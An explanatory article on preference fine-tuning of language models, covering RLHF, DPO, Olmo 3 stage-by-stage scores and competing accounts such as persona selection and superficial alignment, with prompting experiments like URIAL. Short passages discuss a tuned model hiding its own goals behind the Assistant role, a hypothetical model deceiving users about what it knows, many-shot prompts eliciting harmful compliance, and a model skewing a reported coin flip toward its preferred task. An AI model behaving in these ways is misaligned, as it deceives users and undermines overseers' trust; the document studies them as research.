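# Experiments that could tell apart the main explanations of preference fine-tuning in language models

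## What happens to a language model during preference fine-tuning?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this stage the model learns from judgements about which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. By then it has already trained on trillions of words and can continue almost any document. Developers use preference judgements, together with other training, to turn it into an assistant that answers helpfully, honestly and without doing harm. Researchers disagree about whether preference fine-tuning draws out abilities the model already had, picks one character out of many, adjusts style, or updates the model on evidence.

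### Pretraining and the base model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast body of text and adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really come next receive higher probability. For a text of T tokens, training lowers this sum:

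loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token T | all earlier tokens)]

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true, polite or useful. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that internet text contains insults, falsehoods and private details, so a model that imitates it well will sometimes produce them too. Imitating this text also gives the model skills. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions without specific training in any of these tasks.

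Pretraining produces a base model, which spreads its probability over the plausible continuations of a text. Given the text "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with "Lima". It may also continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", since quiz questions often appear in lists, or with an irritated reply like those on homework forums. An assistant puts nearly all of its probability on answering the question.

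### Midtraining

Many developers now add a shorter stage of text prediction on selected documents, called midtraining, before any training as an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI's unusually detailed report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of midtraining, then 50 or 100 billion more so that the model can handle longer documents. Midtraining used under 2% of the total tokens but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's combined mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8.

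The content of those 100 billion tokens matters when comparing a model before and after tuning. About 6% was instruction data (requests with good answers), and about 8% was worked reasoning written by other models. Some of the instruction data came from the supervised fine-tuning set of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3, with blank lines replacing the special markers that separate speakers. The team also chose the mixture partly by briefly instruction-tuning candidate models and comparing their scores. So a modern "base model" can have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. If it answers questions when prompted cleverly, that ability may come from midtraining and not from ordinary web pages.

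### Supervised fine-tuning

All later training that shapes the assistant is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model on them with the same next-token loss as before, usually computed only on the answer tokens. Unlike the earlier training text, every example now shows an assistant responding to a user.

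In early work, people wrote many of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3's come largely from other language models, with about 2.3 million examples for the 7B version that reasons at length before answering. Supervised fine-tuning can only show the model what to imitate, so preference data is used to show that one acceptable answer is better than another, or that a fluent answer is bad.

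### Collecting preferences

In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer samples two or more responses to a prompt and asks a person to pick the better one. The person follows written guidelines, and the usual criteria are that a response be helpful, honest and harmless. These criteria can conflict. For example, a full and accurate answer to a question about making a nerve agent is helpful and honest but very harmful, so the people who write and apply the guidelines have to decide which criteria matter more.

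People often disagree about which response is better. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gathers agreement rates from three well-known datasets. Two annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in the data of Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and 72% in that of Ouyang and colleagues (2022). Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in the Stiennon data, but only 63% in the data of Bai and colleagues (2022). Each dataset's annotators came from either the United States alone or the United States and Southeast Asia. Preference fine-tuning therefore trains models on a noisy signal from a narrow group of people.

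### From judgements to rewards

A list of choices is awkward to train on directly, so the classic procedure first fits a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single number, r. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

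The formula's predictions depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every response would not change them. The formula also assumes that a single scale underlies the judgements, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it averages over annotators who want different things.

### The objective and its two terms

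The developer then tunes the language model to produce responses that earn high reward, with a brake. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

Expected reward is the average score of responses that the tuned model generates. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the log-probability that the tuned model gives a response minus the log-probability that the starting model gives it, averaged over responses generated by the tuned model. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the tuned model gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under the starting model. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

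A toy case shows how reward trades off against the divergence penalty. Suppose only two responses exist, the starting model gives each 50%, and response A earns one point more than B. Raising A to 90% adds 0.4 to expected reward and produces a divergence of 0.37. With β at 1, the net gain is 0.03, whereas stopping at 73% would give 0.12. With β at 0.1, the penalty at 90% is only about 0.04, so raising A to 90% or higher is worthwhile.

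Korbak and colleagues show that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimal model is degenerate, giving all its probability to the single highest-scoring response. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the objective itself penalises putting probability on any other response. Researchers have seen reward-only training reduce fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story writing and code. With the penalty, the optimal model is a reweighted version of the starting model, and every response the starting model could produce keeps some probability.

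In theoretical treatments, the "starting model" is often the pretrained model, but in most pipelines it is the model after supervised fine-tuning. In that case, the penalty keeps the assistant close to a model that was already an assistant.

### Direct preference optimisation

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it takes a lot of compute and is easy to get wrong. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective with one round of training directly on the preference pairs.

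The idea rests on a piece of algebra. At the optimum of the objective above, the reward of a response equals

β × log(tuned probability / starting probability) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The formula then predicts human choices using only the language model's own probabilities, so the developer can drop the separate reward model and adjust the language model until its log-ratios predict the recorded choices.

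Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made the chosen response e⁵ (about 148) times more probable than it was at the start, and the rejected one 148 times less probable. The log-ratios are then 5 and −5, so the gap is 10. Multiplying by β gives an implied reward difference of 1, which again corresponds to a 73% probability that the chosen response is preferred. For a response of 300 tokens, a 148-fold increase means raising each token's probability by less than 2% on average.

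The equivalence is exact only if choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, ample data covers the possible responses, and training reaches the optimum. Real runs don't fully meet these conditions. DPO learns from a fixed file of pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring fresh responses from the model as it changes. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one drops faster. Developers also stop early on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on different tasks peaked at different amounts of preference data and then declined, so they treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

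### Why it is hard to say which stage did what

Few current assistants are post-trained with preference fine-tuning alone, so comparing a model before and after post-training usually doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Olmo 3, for example, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with results a program can check. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, and the model learns to repeat what succeeded. The scores of Olmo 3 Instruct, the 7B model tuned for conversation, show what each stage contributes.

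| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality, judged by a model) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
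| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

The safety score was already 89.5 before the model saw any preference pairs, and DPO added 0.4 points, whereas it added 14.5 points in mathematics. These two rows are surprising if one thinks of preference fine-tuning as the stage that teaches a model to behave well.

Most of Olmo 3's preference pairs record no human judgement of helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. For the reasoning version, the chosen response comes from a strong model (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a weak model of the same family (Qwen3 0.6B). The conversational version adds pairs ranked by GPT-4.1, and about a tenth of its pairs use prompts from safety datasets. The gain from training depends on the contrast between the two responses. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a development model to imitate only the chosen responses, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, but it rose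 to 72.9 when they used DPO to train the same model to prefer those responses over the weak ones. This is preference fine-tuning in the technical sense, but findings about it need not carry over to training on human judgements of conduct.

The stages also interact. On the reasoning version, supervised fine-tuning alone gave an average of 70.1. Adding DPO gave 72.7, adding reinforcement learning gave 71.9, and adding both gave 74.1, which is a little less than the two separate gains would sum to. These are single runs, so the small shortfall should not carry much weight. More awkward is that the boundaries between stages blur:

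- Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct does not start from the base model. It starts from the reasoning version after its own supervised fine-tuning, because that raised the average score by 3.3 points.
- The "checkable" stage includes general chat, about 29% of the prompts for the conversational version, and for open-ended chat the reward is another language model's opinion of the response. That is close to preference training under a different name.
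- The reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty, so the objective with two terms does not describe it.

An experiment that compares only the base model with the finished assistant measures the sum of all this.

### Open releases with checkpoints from each stage

Researchers can study the stages separately using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training. Most developers of downloadable models release only the finished model, and some withhold the base model, as with Qwen3 32B. A few publish all the checkpoints along with the data.

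Olmo 3 is the most complete release. It includes intermediate pretraining checkpoints and two lines of post-training, one for reasoning and one for conversation, each with a checkpoint after every stage. A third variant, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, is useful in the same way. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a release with thousands of intermediate checkpoints and a pipeline that also ends with training on verifiable rewards.

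Training for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, stops before that last step. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes pretraining on 11.2 trillion tokens, midtraining on about 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, supervised fine-tuning, and then a variant of DPO called anchored preference optimisation. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints*, the company saved the model every 94.4 billion tokens during pretraining and again after each step of post-training. To recover performance on long documents, the developers made the final model by blending nine parts preference-tuned weights with one part weights from an earlier midtraining checkpoint. The checkpoint from before the blend is therefore the better one for studying the preference stage.

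Other series vary the order of the training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several models stage by stage, including the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B, which goes through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists checkpoint sequences for OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, for Tülu 3, and for Zephyr 7B. The Zephyr sequence has only three checkpoints: the base model Mistral 7B, a supervised checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint. Any difference between the last two comes from preference fine-tuning.

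Such series make new kinds of test possible. For example, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask how much extra information SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B need to do a task well at random initialisation, after pretraining and after post-training. However, none of the models in these series has more than 32 billion parameters, and many of the experiments use versions with 8 billion or fewer.

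## What do the four accounts claim, and where do their predictions conflict?

The four accounts arose separately from an informal view among developers, an experiment in supervised fine-tuning, a set of essays about language models as simulators of characters, and a piece of algebra. All four could be true at once in their cautious forms. Researchers need a stronger, falsifiable form of each to test them against each other, as well as a rival view that tuning builds something new.

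### Elicitation

The elicitation account holds that models learn little that is fundamentally new after pretraining and that post-training mainly draws out abilities already present. It has no founding paper, so this description comes from *The Persona Selection Model*, in which three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), call it a common view among some AI developers before presenting their own account. In the paper's example, pretraining data contains good and bad code, so a base model that can write good code often writes bad code because bad code is the likelier continuation. Tuning makes good code the default.

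The weak form of the account is that a base model can do most of what the assistant can do, given the right prompt or enough attempts. The strong form is that tuning adds no ability.

The strong form needs a definition of "already had". Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who draws 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, and might conclude that the model already had the ability. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, a model with no ability would be right 25% of the time by guessing. A long enough prompt can also teach a model a skill it lacked. An experiment can therefore refute the strong form only if the researcher decides beforehand how many attempts to allow, how long the prompt can be and what score to expect from guessing.

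Marks and colleagues think it is very poorly understood whether the account is true, and they cite one result on each side. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, as the account predicts. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Both tasks have answers that a program can check, so we can't infer much from either result about training on judgements of conduct.

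### Superficial alignment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial-alignment account in *LIMA*. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this account, a base model can already phrase and lay out an answer in many ways, and tuning determines which of them it uses. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

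LIMA tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the fine-tuned model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. This is good evidence that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning can get good answers from a pretrained model. It is weaker evidence about preference fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model had none and DaVinci003 started from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate what human feedback added.

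Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" are not precisely defined in the hypothesis. As a result, supporters have pointed to three different facts, namely that a few examples, changes to a few weights, or a good prompt can be enough. Some critics have taken the hypothesis to mean that scores should stop rising after a little tuning, and have shown that on many tasks they keep rising.

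One such critique, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), breaks the hypothesis into separate claims, including that a model gains its knowledge entirely in pretraining and that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities. Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely", which is easier to defend because a single new fact learned during tuning would disprove "entirely" but not "almost entirely".

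Under the weak form of this account, much of the visible difference between a base model and an assistant is style and format, which a few examples can produce. Under the strong form, tuning teaches only style and format. Defenders of the strong form have to explain results such as DPO adding 14.5 points to Olmo 3 Instruct's score on competition mathematics. They might argue that the tuned model shows more of its working or puts its final answer where the grading program looks for it, and an experiment could check both explanations.

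*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out a gap in supporters' usual argument that alignment is superficial because superficial methods can achieve it. Ordinary tuning may reach the same score in a different way. The paper separated out the superficial part of what a tuned model had learned, added only that part to the base model, and compared the result with the fully tuned model. The superficial part accounted for much of the gain, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not all of it. That result favours the weak form over the strong one.

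Elicitation and superficial alignment differ on how much tuning changes the model, though people often treat them as the same idea. Making a strategy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts succeed nearly every time could take a lot of training and change how the model reasons. That would still be elicitation, but it would hardly be a change of format.

### Persona selection

The persona-selection account began as a claim about text prediction. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas starts from the people who wrote the training data, each of whom had beliefs and desires, formed an intention from them, and wrote accordingly. A model that predicts such text starts with no fixed beliefs of its own, but the words so far narrow down the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished between the rule that generates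 text and the characters that appear in it. One predictive model can produce characters who want different things, just as the same laws of physics govern people with opposite aims.

Marks and colleagues, who claim no originality for these ideas, extended them to post-training. In a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", they argue, the model is writing a character. Their formal statement has four parts:

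1. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas. This includes hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, for example helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates the distribution, with the training examples as evidence. If developers train the model to give reply y to prompt x, hypotheses on which the Assistant would reply y gain weight, and hypotheses on which it wouldn't lose weight.
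3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of the conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the system behaves. To predict its behaviour, ask what the Assistant would do.

The list of claims that *The Persona Selection Model* disowns is just as important for testing it:

- **Completeness.** The Assistant's character may not explain everything the system does.
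- **No new abilities.** No character in pretraining knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it in post-training. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax.
- **One consistent character.** A prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can make it comply with the next one. On this account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.
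- **Always staying in character.** When a user asks an assistant to repeat one word many times, the output can degenerate into text that resembles pretraining data.
- **A perfect performance.** A model may claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 because the model itself is bad at such comparisons, whatever character it is simulating.

Each exception is reasonable, but each also makes the account harder to disprove. One commenter on the post complained that most of its evidence would have seemed to fit the account even if the results had been the opposite.

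The weak form of the account holds that assistants draw heavily on characters from pretraining. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the post, places the refinements of post-training "roughly within the space of existing personas". The strong form holds that the Assistant's character explains all of the system's goal-directed behaviour and lies within the range that pretraining supplied. Marks and colleagues call something close to this the "operating system" view, because the model only runs the character, as a computer runs a program. At the other extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the tuned model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure where current systems fall between the two.

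Behaviour alone may not be enough to tell explanations apart, as a hypothetical case from the post shows. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is lying. The answers about the Olympics could be identical in both cases, so a researcher would have to examine the model's internal activity to tell which had happened.

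### Two different Bayesian claims

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a prior probability on new evidence. Two groups have applied it to preference fine-tuning, and later writers often conflate their claims.

Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning as Bayesian inference over responses. The prior is the starting model's distribution over responses, and the evidence is the reward. The posterior is the optimal distribution under a KL penalty, which reweights the starting distribution by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. This result doesn't involve authors or characters, and it holds for any reward, even a count of commas. A real model may still differ from the posterior, because training may stop short of the optimum or the network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly.

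*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) claims that a good predictor of text has to estimate the state of the world behind it. The paper compares the training data to the view from a camera, where predicting what the camera will show next requires estimating things it can't see. New text can therefore change a model's estimate of a hidden cause. In one example, a model is given the news that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little information about him, it may infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there was an earthquake.

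Hubinger and colleagues count prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as ways of supplying such observations, though they doubt whether this is the best framework for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also think language models, at least larger ones, are unlikely to simulate a single author and nothing else, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They treat the speaker's character as one of many hidden variables, along with the date, the place and the website.

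The two claims make different predictions about prompts outside the training data. Suppose that, for advice questions of all kinds, a base model gives 20% probability to a careful speaker and 80% to a careless one. Asked about chest pain, the careful speaker recommends a doctor 90% of the time and the careless one 10% of the time. Developers then train the model on a reply that recommends a doctor. If the model updates its estimate of the speaker by Bayes' rule, the probability of a careful speaker rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, so the model should also give more careful advice about car brakes. The formula for responses also raises the probability of recommending a doctor for chest pain, but it does not change the answers about brakes unless the reward favours some of them over others. Real training moves a model much less per example, but the two predictions still differ in the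 same way.

Bayesian conditioning has a weak form, in which tuning often shifts a model roughly as evidence would, and a strong form, in which the tuned model is the base model conditioned on evidence, with no other change. Marks and colleagues call the version about hidden context the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, and judge it somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence.

One reason Marks and colleagues give is an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a user's message that promised the model one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and cut the message off just before the result. In one version, heads led to a simple probability problem and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, it gave substantially higher probability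 to the side that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically split the probability about evenly. If tuning had only changed the model's picture of the Assistant, the tuned model should have split it evenly too, because the user was reporting the result. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, one being that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. The two models differ by all of post-training, so preference fine-tuning may not be the cause.

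### The new-learning alternative

According to all four accounts, preference fine-tuning mostly uses what the model already learned in pretraining. The new-learning alternative is that tuning builds mechanisms the base model lacked. Without this alternative, evidence that tuned models reuse old abilities would not count against any of the explanations being compared.

New learning is possible in principle. Reinforcement learning has turned networks with random starting weights into superhuman players of chess, shogi and Go without using any human games. Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect elicitation instead in assistants. First, simulating characters is already a flexible way of producing goal-directed behaviour. Second, the training data consists almost entirely of conversations that a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly have. Third, deep learning probably tends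 to adapt existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. These are arguments from plausibility, not measurements. They also expect the case for elicitation to weaken if developers scale up post-training massively.

The weak form of the new-learning account is that tuning adds a few mechanisms, such as one for calling tools, to a model that otherwise reuses what it already had. This is compatible with the weak forms of the other accounts. The strong form of the new-learning account is that most of the behaviour distinguishing the assistant from the base model depends on mechanisms built during tuning.

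### Overlaps between the accounts

The four accounts overlap, so they shouldn't be scored as independent competitors. Marks and colleagues use the language of elicitation when they say that post-training "elicits and refines" a persona, but their formal statement describes a Bayesian update about a speaker. They also use the elicitation account to argue for their own, reasoning that the less a model learns in post-training, the more completely its characters should explain its behaviour. They present "fine-tuning = conditioning" as an especially strict version of elicitation. A result that supports conditioning on speakers will therefore usually also support persona selection and elicitation.

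The weak forms of the four accounts could all be true together. Pretraining would supply the abilities and the characters, tuning would make one character the default, roughly as evidence would, and much of what users notice would be a change of style. The accounts conflict in their strong forms, so experiments have to test those.

### What makes a prediction discriminating

A discriminating prediction is an outcome that one account makes much more probable than another does. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

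odds after the result = odds before × P(result | account A) / P(result | account B)

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between two accounts, A and B. If an experimental result has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.125, and belief in A rises from 50% to only 53%. If the probability under B is 0.1 instead, the ratio is 9 and belief in A rises to 90%. A researcher who started with only 20% belief in A would end at 69% in the second case.

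Ten independent results with a ratio of 1.125 would raise belief in A from 50% to 76%, less than a single result with a ratio of 9 would. Ten experiments on similar models with similar data are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller. However, a test that can only weakly support an account can count more heavily against it. If the expected result has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, the probability that it fails to appear is 0.1 under A and 0.2 under B. A failure would therefore halve the odds on A, lowering belief in it from 50% to 33%.

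Elicitation, superficial alignment and persona selection all predict that a clever prompt will probably make a base model behave like an assistant, and only the strong form of new learning predicts that it probably won't. A prompt that works is therefore good evidence against the strong form of new learning, but it barely helps to choose among the other three accounts. Proponents of the four accounts haven't published probabilities for such results, so anyone applying the formula has to choose them, and should do so before seeing the result.

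### Predictions on six tests

Six kinds of test recur in the research:

- **Prompting the base model** means trying to get the assistant's behaviour without changing any weights.
- **Data curves** show how scores change as the amount of tuning data grows.
- **Reweighting** tests compare the probabilities that the base and tuned models give to the same responses.
- **Pretraining ablations** train matched models on texts that differ in one respect, for instance in how they portray AI systems, and then tune the models identically.
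- **Internal comparisons** ask whether the same features, meaning patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts, drive behaviour before and after tuning.
- **Transfer** tests train one narrow behaviour and look for changes in others.

The table gives the predictions of the strong forms. Most cells are inferences from the statements above, because few of these predictions appear in the original papers. Marks and colleagues list working out such predictions as future research. "Silent" means that an account is compatible with either result.

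In the row on data curves, the "ceiling" is the best score the base model reaches with a fixed number of attempts. The two accounts that start from a prior over speakers predict that an unlikely speaker needs more evidence, and so more examples, than a likely one.

In the row on pretraining ablations, conditioning over responses makes an unusually exact prediction. Suppose one base model's odds of producing response A rather than response B are twice a matched model's. If both models receive the same reward with the same β, the formula multiplies their odds by the same number, so the first model's odds should still be twice the second's after tuning. This applies only when the KL penalty measures each tuned model's divergence from its own base model. If supervised fine-tuning comes first, the starting odds have to come from the supervised checkpoints.

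Persona selection and conditioning over speakers agree in most rows because persona selection, stated formally, is a version of conditioning over speakers. They differ mainly on transfer. Conditioning, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, should also change what the model assumes about the date, the place and other circumstances.

| Test | Elicitation | Superficial alignment | Persona selection | Conditioning over responses | Conditioning over speakers | New learning |
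|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the base model | Closes the gap in ability | A few well-styled examples close the whole gap | Sample dialogues reproduce the Assistant's traits | Silent | Prompts and tuning have the same effect | A large gap remains |
| Data curves | Gains stop at the base model's ceiling | Gains stop after about 1,000 examples | Familiar characters need fewer examples | Silent | Likelier speakers need fewer examples | Gains continue past the base model's ceiling |
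| Reweighting | The tuned model's correct answers turn up in repeated base samples | Changes fall mainly on words of style and format | Silent | Changes fit the reward formula | Silent | Some correct answers never turn up in repeated base samples |
| Pretraining ablations | Silent | Silent | The Assistant's traits follow the altered texts | The ratio of odds between matched models stays the same | Traits follow the altered texts | Identical tuning removes the difference |
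| Internal comparison | Features from pretraining drive the abilities | Only features for style and format change | Features for characters in stories also drive the Assistant | Silent | Prompts and tuning shift the same features | Features absent from the base model drive the behaviour |
| Transfer | Silent | Only style carries over | Traits change together if they go together in characters | Silent | Traits and assumed circumstances change together | Changes spread to similar tasks, whatever the character |

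## Can a base model be made to act like the tuned one without changing its weights?

A researcher can try to get assistant behaviour out of a base model without further training, either by writing a better prompt or by drawing many samples and picking out good ones. If this reproduces the tuned model's behaviour, the base model could already produce it, though tuning may still have created a new way of reaching the same answers. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better prompt or more samples might have succeeded.

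### Fourteen sample conversations

In an early experiment at Anthropic, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of the user's message. In each conversation, an AI assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, before any of the tests existed. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters.

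The team wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse response, and measured how often a model favoured the better one. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models gained more from it. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but toxicity seemed to fall with model size when the prompt was used.

None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet harmlessness scores also rose. The persona-selection account explains this easily, because a character who is polite and accurate probably also wouldn't help someone build a bomb. Superficial alignment could explain it too, since polite writing on the internet rarely contains abuse or bomb recipes, and adopting that style might be enough to make responses less harmful. The result therefore favours persona selection only modestly.

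These tests compare prompted models with unprompted ones or with each other, so they don't show how close a prompt comes to preference fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to have limits. A prompted model may imitate an honest-sounding person and falsely imply that it can book a flight. It can't learn what it is able to do from its pretraining data, so honesty about itself is one trait that probably requires information from tuning.

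### Three examples and a set of instructions

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, cut the prompt to 1,011 tokens and compared the results with tuned models. Their method, URIAL, puts the same prompt before every request. The prompt starts with general instructions adapted from those for Llama 2 Chat, Meta's tuned version of Llama 2. It then gives three questions with example answers, on types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open warmly, use numbered points where appropriate and close with a short summary. The third declines to help with torture and suggests alternatives.

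GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template and 4.33 with the URIAL prompt, close to Llama 2 Chat's 4.47. At 70 billion parameters, the base model with URIAL scored slightly higher than the chat model.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues then tried URIAL on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded from 1 to 10. The tuned model had the higher average in all nine pairs they compared. The table shows five of these pairs, with Lin and colleagues' scores where they exist.

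| Model | Lin's test: base + URIAL | Lin's test: tuned | MT-Bench: base + URIAL | MT-Bench: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | 4.79 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Of the tuned models that Lin and colleagues compared with their base versions, only the Llama 2 Chat models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. URIAL outperformed the tuned Mistral model, but that model had only supervised fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence about the preference stage.

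Llama 3 70B scored lower with URIAL than the older Llama 2 70B, which is odd if the score measures what a model learned in pretraining. The drop comes entirely from the second turn, where Llama 3 scored 5.09 and Llama 2 scored 6.61. URIAL's examples all have a single turn. When Zhao and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 3.1 8B two-turn examples, its second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned model's 7.73. So the prompt accounts for some of the gap between the base and tuned models. Adding more examples stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30.

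Zhao and colleagues found that sampling settings also matter. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn with no examples when decoding always picked the most probable token and penalized repetition. URIAL raised this to only 6.99. Using the three example answers without their questions worked almost as well, at 6.94, but pairing the questions with answers from unrelated categories lowered the score to 4.13. The base model seems to use the examples mainly as a guide to what a good answer looks like.

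A prompt like URIAL restores some tuned behaviours much better than others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* reports that URIAL lowered the average harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B's answers to dangerous requests from 3.84 to 1.29, compared with 1.00 for the chat model. On grade-school mathematics, the prompt raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat model reached 23.0%. The 13-billion-parameter model gained more in mathematics, rising from 6.6% to 17.7%, compared with 32.4% for its chat version.

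### Which tokens change

Lin and colleagues also compared tuned and base models token by token. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. Over 1,000 requests, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. They call positions where it ranked below the top three "shifted". In three pairs of 7B models, they found that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted.

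The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Here", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts rarely shifted. In one answer, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the details of the dog's size. The two models differed most in the first few tokens and agreed more as the answer went on.

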